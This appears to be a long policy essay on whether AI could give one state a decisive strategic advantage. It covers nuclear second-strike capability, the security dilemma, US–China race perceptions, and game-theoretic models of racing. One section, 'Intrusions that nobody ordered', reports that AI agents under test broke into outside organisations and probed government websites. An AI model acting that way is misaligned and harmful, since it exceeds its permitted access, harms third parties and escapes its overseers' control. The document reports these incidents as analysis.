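A country with a huge lead in AI would still not dominate a rival that could destroy its cities. The United States, Russia and China each try to keep this ability even after suffering a first strike, which is called a second-strike capability. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, consider how AI might remove this capability by helping an attacker destroy the rival's weapons before launch, block the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

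Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are hard to find. The ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors, underwater drones and satellites that pick up a submarine's wake. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was already fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

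Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. American satellites and aircraft probably collect more images than human analysts can examine, and AI could search them much faster. It would not need to find each truck's exact location, because in most unclassified models of an attack on these missiles, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a truck might be. If AI shrank that area, the attacker would need fewer warheads for each truck.

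Winter-Levy regards cyberattack on command systems as the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker, but also the hardest to assess. An attacker might blind the rival's early-warning systems or block its leaders' orders. Even a short delay could give the attacker time to find more submarines and launchers. The "wonder weapon" that the Modern War Institute imagines would work partly this way.

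Missile defence would have to stop any remaining missiles. Defenders have less than 30 minutes to track warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them with interceptors. AI could predict the warheads' paths more accurately, help distinguish them from decoys and perhaps design cheaper interceptors.

### Fearon's reply

In the volume from Perry World House and RAND, Fearon argues that none of this would reliably work against a country that had arranged its forces well. He says even a superintelligence couldn't break the laws of physics or predict the toss of a coin in a closed room, so a commander who chose hiding places or lines of attack at random would remain unpredictable.

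Each method of attack has countermeasures, many of them cheap. Navies can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon notes that if submarines became easy to detect at sea, countries could keep missile submarines in large inland lakes, beyond the reach of an enemy navy. Armies can hang netting over roads and build dummy launchers. Governments can separate command systems more strictly from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if the government has been destroyed.

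Missile defence is the weakest part of the claimed route. Attackers can build decoys more cheaply than defenders can build interceptors, and they can use missiles that change course unpredictably. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would stop only missiles, and Fearon points out that countries could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

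He also stresses that nobody could rehearse the attack. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned on the first attempt, against an enemy trying to deceive them. An AI might report a high chance of success, but it would have no real trials to base that figure on. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI that claimed to be completely certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

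The main weakness in this reply is that it relies on defenders having time to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that America's first Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is not due for completion until 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly accelerated science, an attacker might find new weaknesses faster than a defender could fix them.

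Attackers also need time. They would have to build sensors and interceptors in huge numbers, while a defender can put up netting within weeks. The delay in building submarines therefore weakens Fearon's case less than it first appears. A cyberattack, however, needs little new hardware and could come without warning. Fearon expects its effects to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival recovered.

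The disagreement is partly about inventions that nobody can yet describe. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail an enemy's leaders, but he considers near-universal mind control fanciful. He also thinks useful discussion of policy becomes impossible if people may attribute any power at all to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable. That is true, but it is only a reason to be uncertain whether nuclear deterrence would survive, not to be confident that it would fail.

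### Why a few surviving weapons are enough

Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and its enemy has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one. If these chances are independent, the enemy will sink all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. Winter-Levy says that a single surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Even if the enemy had a 99 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, there would be about a one in ten chance that at least one survived. The enemy would also have to deal with mobile launchers, bombers and missile silos at the same time.

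Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, writes in her summary that a 95 per cent effective first strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. Such a strike against 600 warheads would leave 30. A few of those could kill millions of people, and hardly any political goal would be worth that.

Fearon explains why such a small force matters so much. A country once had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do whatever it liked to the population, but nuclear weapons let it skip that step. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

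So explosive economic growth would not by itself let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. The leader could still gain a great deal, for example by seizing disputed territory that the rival would not risk nuclear war to defend. Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally certain to use them on their behalf. A leader in AI might be able to dominate many of these countries, but it would not have a decisive strategic advantage while its nuclear-armed rivals remained independent.

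### How long leads last

A lead must also last while others try to copy it. The Cipher Brief estimates that the best American models are three to seven months ahead of openly available Chinese ones, which suggests that followers have kept fairly close. That gap is about as large as the one at the start of the example. But outsiders cannot easily compare private models, so a developer that hid its best work might have a longer lead than outsiders realised.

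Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why leads may stay short. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. A follower can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's (distillation) or steal the leader's model. Observers generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where the top level means withstanding a determined effort by a well-resourced state. Reaching level four or five would probably take much longer than a few months.

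In the example, a theft after six months would cut the gap from 30 months to almost nothing. But if the thief lacked the chips or skills to use the stolen model for its own research, the gap would grow again by four months' worth of progress every month. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Their argument is quite convincing at today's pace of research, but at five times that pace spies would have to keep stealing new models, and the leader would have a strong reason to improve its security after the first theft.

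The lead must also last long enough to be useful, and The Cipher Brief argued that armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons, slow progress in robotics could delay the benefits of better AI.

Together, these delays make a brief lead much less dangerous. In the last row of the table, the gap grows to 30 months and shrinks to six within a year. Building a national missile defence would take far longer than that, so the leader would probably lose most of its advantage before the defence worked. A decisive advantage would require a lead that lasted for years, AI that could also build weapons very quickly, or an attack that worked through software alone. All three are possible, but the evidence so far does not make any of them likely.

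### Acting on the belief

Patell and Guest also think it far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible. They cite a forthcoming analysis that finds it unlikely even for a country that alone had powerful AI. But they warn that security officials may come to see the threat as more real as AI advances, even if the technical question remains open.

In the volume that contains Fearon's chapter, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence and stability than how soon it arrives or what it can actually do. Even a government that thought a rival had only a one in ten chance of gaining a decisive advantage would believe it faced a one in ten chance of losing its independence.

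Russia has already reacted in a similar way to a much less powerful technology, American missile defence. These defences cannot stop an arsenal the size of Russia's, and experts expect this to remain true for a long time. Yet Fearon notes that Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a warhead across an ocean, partly because it worried about the defences and about America's withdrawal from the treaty that had limited them. Governments may likewise act on the belief that AI could give a rival a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage is possible.

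## How a rival's AI comes to be seen as a threat

Russia's reaction to American missile defences is an example of what the political scientist John Herz called the security dilemma in 1950. States with no common authority to protect them acquire power to be safe from one another. Each state's gain makes the others less safe, so they acquire more power too. All of them end up better armed but no more secure, even if none of them wants a war.

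In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. One measure of the first factor is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack.

Suppose two countries buy forces that can be used equally well for attack or defence, and each feels safe only if it could repel everything the other has. If 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of attack, both can spend $10 billion and feel safe. If offsetting a dollar of attack takes two dollars of defence, a country facing $10 billion needs $20 billion, its rival then needs $40 billion, and no pair of budgets can make both feel safe. But if each country bought only equipment that was useless for attack, and could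 see that the other had done the same, both would feel safe because neither could attack.

| | Others can tell defence from offence | Others cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is easier | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but an aggressor has the advantage | The most dangerous case: every build-up looks threatening, and striking first pays |
| Defence is easier | The safest case | States alarm one another, but all of them can be safe at once |

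### Whether AI favours attack

Even for cyberattack, where the evidence is most direct, the balance is unclear. Michael Sulmeyer, formerly the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that attackers have rarely achieved broad and lasting effects because they struggled to predict what their operations would do and to assemble enough experts. AI agents could relieve the shortage of experts fairly directly. Predicting how a foreign power grid will respond to an attack seems harder, because the attacker can't experiment on it without revealing itself.

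Defenders can use the same tools. Suppose AI reveals a flaw in hospital software to an attacker and to the software's maker on the same day. If the maker takes a week to write a repair and the hospital takes two months to install it, the attacker has more than two months to break in. If AI also writes and tests the repair, and the hospital installs it automatically, the attacker may have only a day or two. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that defenders could gain more than attackers because they can delay and obstruct intruders. But for that to happen, AI must do defensive work reliably and defenders must keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. The paper also warns that AI components could themselves become targets if they hold too much information or control too many systems.

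Whether a rival's AI is seen as a threat may differ between countries and from year to year. A government that expects its own hospitals and utilities to install software patches slowly will see a rival's coding model as a weapon, even if a better-organised country would see it as a tool for fixing software.

The large data centres that house AI cannot be moved or hidden. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, stresses their dependence on substations, high-voltage lines and cooling systems. AI might therefore help to defend networks while remaining easy to attack itself, which would give both sides a reason to worry about who strikes first.

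### A data centre with two uses

AI looks most troubling on Jervis's second variable, which is whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Fixed fortifications are a classic example of recognisably defensive preparations, because they cannot be used to invade. Nothing visible about a data centre rules out its use for attack.

The owner of a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips could train a model to design medicines in the spring and a model to find flaws in software in the summer. A foreign intelligence agency could photograph the building and estimate its electricity use, but neither would reveal which model the chips were training. The owner could switch from one model to the other within hours, without moving any machines.

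Even if the agency learned what each model was for, it would not know whether to worry. A model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair its own networks or break into other people's, because most countries run much of the same software. A model that can predict whether a molecule will cure a disease may also help predict whether it will poison people. A single frontier model may do all of this, in which case the owner has no separate medical model to point to.

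The owner could invite foreign inspectors to examine the training data and the finished model. But the inspectors might learn enough to copy the model, and the owner could change its use after they left. An honest owner may therefore decide that proving the work is medical isn't worth the risk, and rivals would have trouble telling its refusal from that of an owner with something to hide.

Governments sometimes mix civilian and military uses deliberately. FPRI claims that a 2024 Chinese initiative plans over 300 data centres that combine commercial and defence functions. American officials can hardly treat such sites as purely civilian, even though many of the sites may be used almost entirely for ordinary commercial work.

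Rivals can judge the purpose of some preparations more easily than others. A factory that fits explosives to drones is clearly military, and a campaign to repair old software in water plants threatens nobody. Purpose is hardest to judge for the large general-purpose models behind most fears about AGI.

### What outsiders can measure

During the Cold War, American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, and each silo held a weapon of roughly known power. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall writes that making a nuclear weapon requires enrichment plants and leaves radioactive traces, whereas AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which exist in dozens of facilities around the world.

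Measuring these inputs gives only a rough idea of how capable a rival's AI is. If one laboratory's methods are three times as efficient as another's, it can match the other with a third of the chips, and an observer who counted only chips would badly underestimate it. Intelligence agencies could also try to learn about methods, but these are much easier to hide than a building because they can fit in a short memo.

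Test results are more direct evidence, but they can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model may do well because its training data included the answers, or because the test rewards a narrow skill. It may do badly because its developer has trained the public version to refuse dangerous requests, so a foreign tester learns little about what the developer's own staff can do with it. Developers also choose what to publish. A firm seeking investors has reason to exaggerate, while a government laboratory may prefer to publish nothing. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) reports that participants at a 2025 conference complained of a lack of evidence-based evaluation and of shifting definitions of AGI.

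These difficulties matter most near the point where governments might act. Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS divides the future into four phases: both the United States and China are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, and finally both have it. He cautions that the phases may blur if the arrival of AGI is neither sudden nor observable. A government could then believe its rival was on the cusp of AGI when the rival was years away or already had it. Stokes recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems.

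Better tracking would reduce these errors but could not show what AGI would let its owner do. In a RAND exercise about a sudden breakthrough, participants disagreed partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who expected a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

### Companies as instruments of the state

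Governments must also decide whether to treat a foreign company's AI as belonging to its government. Private companies build most frontier models, and a foreign observer may regard those companies as parts of the state. Jervis noted in an earlier book that leaders tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and better planned than it is. They know about the quarrels within their own government but see mostly the results of quarrels within their rival's.

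The program AlphaGo is an early example of a commercial demonstration that drew a foreign military's attention. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built it to play the board game Go, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Elsa Kania, an American scholar of the Chinese military, wrote in 2017 that Chinese military thinkers saw the match as a sign of what AI could do in command and strategy. Their reading was reasonable, since a general also has to plan several moves ahead of an opponent, but DeepMind had been pursuing research, not a weapon for the United States.

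Ties between companies and armed forces make it harder to judge whether a rival's AI is a threat. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and in 2018 it decided not to renew the contract after its employees protested. A Chinese analyst could cite the contract as evidence that Google served the American military, or the protest as evidence that it did not. The Pentagon's 2026 demand that suppliers permit "any lawful use" of their models supports the view that American AI companies serve the military, while Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon is evidence against it.

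American observers face the same problem with China, where the ruling party has much more power over companies. A firm like DeepSeek may be pursuing its founder's ambitions, but Beijing could probably obtain its models. A cautious American planner will therefore treat those models as available to the Chinese state.

### The belief in a race to AGI

Much of the fear in Washington comes from a belief that China is racing the United States to AGI. Officials acted on a version of this belief before the Trump administration began describing AI as a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly out of concern that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

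When a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, there was little public evidence that China was racing to build it. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely examined the commission's report and found little analysis of Chinese intentions. China had long said that it wanted to lead the world in AI, but a country can pursue that aim without trying to build AGI. Lovely argues that the commission failed to show that China was racing, but does not claim to know that it wasn't.

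Stokes considers four ways of interpreting what China is doing and concludes that each captures part of the truth. Other analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from the AI+ Action Plan, which China's government issued in August 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the plan made targets linked to AGI part of the country's modernisation programme. An introduction to the *PLA Daily Translation*, the Chinese military article on AGI and warfare, describes the same plan as an industrial policy that prioritises the spread of AI. Language adds to the confusion, because the Chinese term that translators usually render as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, such as today's chatbots.

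Chinese companies' aims are clearer than their government's. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek hopes to become a driving force in developing AGI and that Zhipu plans to spend the proceeds of a share listing on AGI development. But The Wire China finds no signs of a major state investment in an AGI project like the Manhattan Project. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes the discussion in Beijing as less abstract than in Washington and more concerned with industrial uses.

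Chinese researchers may also be taking another route to AGI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents official support for AI that learns through robots and drones, which its advocates see as both a business and a path to AGI. If these advocates are right, comparisons of chatbots could miss the most important progress. Even if they are wrong, an American official could mistake a policy meant to improve factory robots for a bid for dominance.

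Chinese thinking is also changing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. It also describes Chinese laboratory leaders as openly discussing AI that improves itself, though jacquesthibs's impression is that they take AGI seriously and superintelligence less so. These reports weaken the claim that nobody important in China thinks about AGI. They don't show that the government has begun a crash programme, and it would be unlikely to announce one by warning about extinction.

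A secret programme remains possible, and suspicion of one is hard to dispel. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that a huge military complex near Beijing might conceal a data centre for AGI. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large computing facilities there, but adds that China would try to hide them. If an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a secret programme exists, and a real one would escape public notice 80 per cent of the time, finding no evidence should lower the estimate to about 8 per cent. The estimate falls only slightly because a real programme would probably go unnoticed, but the lack of evidence is still no reason to raise it.

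American fear does not closely follow the measured gap either. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Tests have consistently placed Chinese models months behind American ones, yet people keep finding other reasons to think that China is winning, such as the fact that it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that electricity cannot make up for the advanced chips that China lacks. She also responds to the worry that China is drawing its researchers home, noting that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

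Qian concludes that the fear is more psychological than technical. Her argument persuasively explains why no lead ever seems large enough, but some of the fear is reasonable. A lead of a few months is small, and tests would not reveal a breakthrough that China kept secret. Her evidence shows that China has not caught up, but it does not rule out that China could.

An article in Transformer criticises the people who spread the story of an AI race. It draws on work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has long criticised the idea of such a race, and traces the story back to 2017. It notes that while companies were warning Washington about China, Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI received one worth $249 million. The companies' interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, but the claims could still be true.

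Belief in an AI race could also help cause one. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. Many of the people who told him this first admitted that they were not experts on China. If Chinese officials reason the same way about America, each country may hurry because of an untested belief about the other. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, observes that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many American policy discussions. Her essay calls for cooperation, but a Chinese reader less inclined to cooperate could take the same talk as a reason to speed up.

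### The dispute of September 2026

Stokes published his report on 27 August 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping was due to visit Washington. Within days, news coverage was presenting a study of American options as a proposal to bomb China. The report, Stokes's spoken remarks and the headlines differ in ways that readers of the coverage could easily miss.

None of the nine recommendations in the report's summary mentions an air strike. They include the exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI programme, preparations to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, and diplomatic channels with China on AI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes a blunter passage from the body of the report, in which he calls missile and bomb attacks "the final option" and the most dangerous one. He thought sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

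At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He added that policymakers should start from the nature of the technology and "work backwards" to its implications for policy, as their predecessors had done with nuclear weapons.

The coverage blurred these differences. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the report as saying that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI. TechRadar introduces the same quotation with "should". Both articles say that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, but he only assumes its arrival for the sake of argument. TechRadar also calls him a "US national security officer", although he had left government and was working at a think tank.

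In China, Guancha published *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) on 4 September. The headline says the think tank proposed an attack and calls the idea utterly reckless, but the article's opening uses the milder verb "discuss". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, then repeated the stronger version. It lists the affair as a hazard and carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

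The Global Times commentary went further. It likened talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and presented the "work backwards" remark as an admission that Stokes had wanted to influence policy from the start, though he had been talking about the order in which officials should reason. The commentary also warned that extreme ideas could take the same path into government as Kurt Campbell, a founder of the think tank who later became a senior White House official. The think tank says in another report that it takes no institutional positions (CNAS, 2025). But people move between such organisations and government, so Chinese officials have some reason to read its publications closely.

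Nearly all the errors made the report look more threatening or more official than it was, but an accurate account would still have worried Beijing. Stokes could reasonably reply that a government should study dangerous options before a crisis, if only to learn why to reject them. But as with weapons in the security dilemma, a rehearsal meant to reveal the dangers of an attack may look just like preparation for one.

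The dispute seems to have done limited damage. According to jacquesthibs, Trump said after meeting Xi in November that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The dispute is therefore good evidence of how a threat can grow as people retell it, but it does little to show that such retellings determine what governments do.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

TechRadar reversed the question, asking whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres. It pointed out that models from American companies had repeatedly escaped their tests and attacked outsiders. Several such incidents came to light in 2026, and they suggest another way a government could misjudge a rival.

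Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and in September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

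If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the attack to servers rented by an American company with military customers. They would have found skilled work on a large scale, which until recently suggested that a state was responsible. The US government could truthfully have replied that nobody had ordered the attack, but the Chinese government would have had little reason to believe it, because governments have often denied responsibility for hackers they controlled.

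A single intrusion would probably not start a war. States constantly spy on one another's networks, and they usually respond with accusations or sanctions rather than military force. An intrusion into a power grid or a nuclear warning system during a crisis would be much more dangerous, because leaders might have only minutes to decide what it meant. A government that deliberately sent its agents into a rival's network could also blame a faulty test, and after the events of 2026 the rival could not easily dismiss that explanation.

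## The arms race

The mildest response to a threatening rival is to speed up one's own AI work. A government can do this without acting against the other country, and needs only money and a willingness to drop some precautions. But if the rival speeds up too, neither may gain an advantage, and both may end up with AI that nobody has tested properly.

### Racing and ordinary competition

In an arms race, each side speeds up because the other does. Phone makers also compete, but each would still want a better phone to sell if its rival closed down. By this test, much AI development is ordinary competition, since customers would pay for better models even if China had no AI industry.

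Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a stricter definition, under which a country races to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI mainly aim to get there before anyone else. Such a country would avoid rules that slow its own developers and try to slow its rivals'. They also think a race needs a finish line, and the only plausible one they see is a decisive strategic advantage. There is no race for GDP, for example, because no level of income would end the competition. If AI has no finish line either, falling behind is much less frightening, because a country can catch up later. Anyone who doubts that AI could give a decisive advantage therefore has reason to doubt that there is anything to race for.

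It is unclear whether a race in this sense has begun. The Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers in order to win one, but Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened export controls on chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that cared only about reaching AGI first would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help it get there. Rendall and colleagues also do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

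Some of the disagreement is about what "race" means. The volume from Perry World House and RAND leaves the definition to each contributor and cites an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China.

### Two payoff tables

Game theory can show why two countries might race even if both would prefer not to. Suppose each country chooses once whether to develop AGI carefully or to hurry by cutting back on safety. The country that comes first gets 10 points and the other gets 2. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one hurries, its chance rises to 75 per cent. A country that hurries also creates a 1 per cent chance of a disaster in which both countries would lose 100 points, so the expected loss is 1 point each.

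Two careful countries can each expect 6 points, halfway between 10 and 2. A country that hurries alone can expect 7 points, which is 8 from the race itself minus 1 for the risk of disaster. Each cell below gives Country 1's expected points first.

| Prisoner's dilemma (1 per cent chance of disaster) | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 hurries | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

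Country 1 does better by hurrying whatever Country 2 does. It gets 7 points instead of 6 if Country 2 is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if Country 2 hurries. The same is true of Country 2, so both hurry and get 5 points each, although they could have had 6 each if both had been careful. A promise to be careful would not help, because each country would gain by breaking it.

Now suppose that hurrying brings a 3 per cent chance of the same disaster, which raises the expected cost to 3 points.

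| Stag hunt (3 per cent chance of disaster) | Country 2 is careful | Country 2 hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 hurries | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Country 2 is careful, Country 1 now does better by being careful too, because it gets 6 instead of 5. If Country 2 hurries, Country 1 should still hurry, because it gets 3 instead of 1. The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts. None of them wants to leave, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare instead.

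One game changes into the other when the expected loss from disaster exceeds 2 points, the amount a country can expect to gain in the race itself by hurrying alone. Beyond that point, the countries race only out of distrust. With a 3 per cent chance of disaster, Country 1 should be careful if it thinks Country 2 is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. With a 10 per cent chance, that threshold falls to a little more than one in five.

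### RAND's models

The tables apply a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, though the numbers are invented. In their model the countries face a prisoner's dilemma whenever

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Here A is the value of coming first, B is the value of coming second, c is the expected loss from disaster, and x is the chance that a careful country still comes first against one that hurries. In the tables, x is 0.25 and A − B is 8, so the left side is 2. If c is greater than 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

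The argument rests on three assumptions: exactly one country will develop AGI, each decides without knowing the other's choice, and both agree on all the expected gains and losses. Suppose the last assumption is false, and American leaders put the expected loss from disaster at 3 points while Chinese leaders put it at 1. China then does better by hurrying whatever the United States does, and American leaders who know this will hurry too. Convincing only one government that AGI is dangerous may therefore not change what either country does.

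Abraham and colleagues also assume that the expected cost is the same whether one country hurries or both do, so even a very high risk of disaster never makes it sensible to stay careful against a rival that is racing. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger. For example, if each country that hurried added 3 points to the expected cost, two hurrying countries would each get 0, while a careful country facing a hurrying one would get 1. Each would then be better off being careful whatever the other did. The common claim that America must race if China does depends partly on the belief that American haste would add little to the danger China had already created.

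Governments can also change course after they see what a rival does, so a second version of the model has many rounds. In each round AGI may arrive and end the game. If it doesn't, both countries collect the earnings from ordinary AI products. The countries might agree to be careful on the understanding that if either hurries, both will hurry from then on.

The payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma show how this could work. Assume for simplicity that the products earn the same whatever the countries do. A country that keeps the agreement can expect 6 points. One that breaks it can expect 7 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it doesn't, because its rival will then hurry too. If the chance of AGI in the round is 20 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth 5.4 points on average, so both countries keep it. At 80 per cent, breaking it is worth 6.6, so both break it. Careful development is stable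 in this example as long as AGI is less than 50 per cent likely to arrive before the rival notices the cheating and responds.

In practice, a round is as long as it takes to detect a violation, which could be many months because AI projects are hard to observe. An intelligence explosion would make this worse, because AGI might arrive before anyone could react. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation requires verification, since a country can't punish cheating it doesn't know about.

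Earnings before AGI arrives also affect the outcome. An agreement is easier to sustain if two careful countries earn more from their AI products than two hurrying ones, perhaps because customers trust those products more, and harder to sustain if a country that hurries alone can take its rival's customers. Without any threat of retaliation, the agreement would hold only if a country earned more by being careful than by hurrying alone. With the numbers above, it would have to earn over 0.25 points more per round if AGI had a 20 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and over 4 points more if the chance were 80 per cent. Cooperation is therefore likely to become harder as AGI approaches, which is also when it would be most useful.

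A second set of models from RAND predicts worse outcomes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. The paper then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes the competition worse.

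Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can help the countries cooperate. The results need not conflict, since repetition helps only if a country that has been cheated can still retaliate later. The threat of retaliation would be much weaker if a breakthrough could disarm the loser. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once he adds to his model the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI. Both sets of models therefore suggest that fear of a shared disaster can make cooperation possible when trust alone cannot.

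### Giving up safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race among any number of teams, each of which chooses how much safety to give up. The model has five main parts:

- Each team has a capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
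- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 that takes every precaution scores 0.2. A weaker team with a capability of 0.9 can beat it by cutting its safety to 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.4 but also a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

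The maximum capability, µ, represents how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 2, the best possible team has an advantage of 2 points over the worst, while a team gains only 1 point by giving up all precautions. An enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses the level of safety that suits it best, given what the others do. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster with n teams is

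1 − µ / (e × n)

or zero if µ is at least e × n. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams produce a 60 per cent chance of disaster. In a crowded race each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. The benefit of cutting safety, which is a better chance of beating everyone else, does not shrink in the same way.

Information about capability makes the race even more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

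| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, because it will probably lose otherwise. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes risks when the runner-up is close. Its safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 1, a leader 0.3 points ahead accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while a leader 1 point ahead takes every precaution.

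Adding teams can make the race safer. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, having more teams makes it less likely that a weak, reckless one will win. With µ at 10 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is about 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, though the race is fairly safe in those conditions either way.

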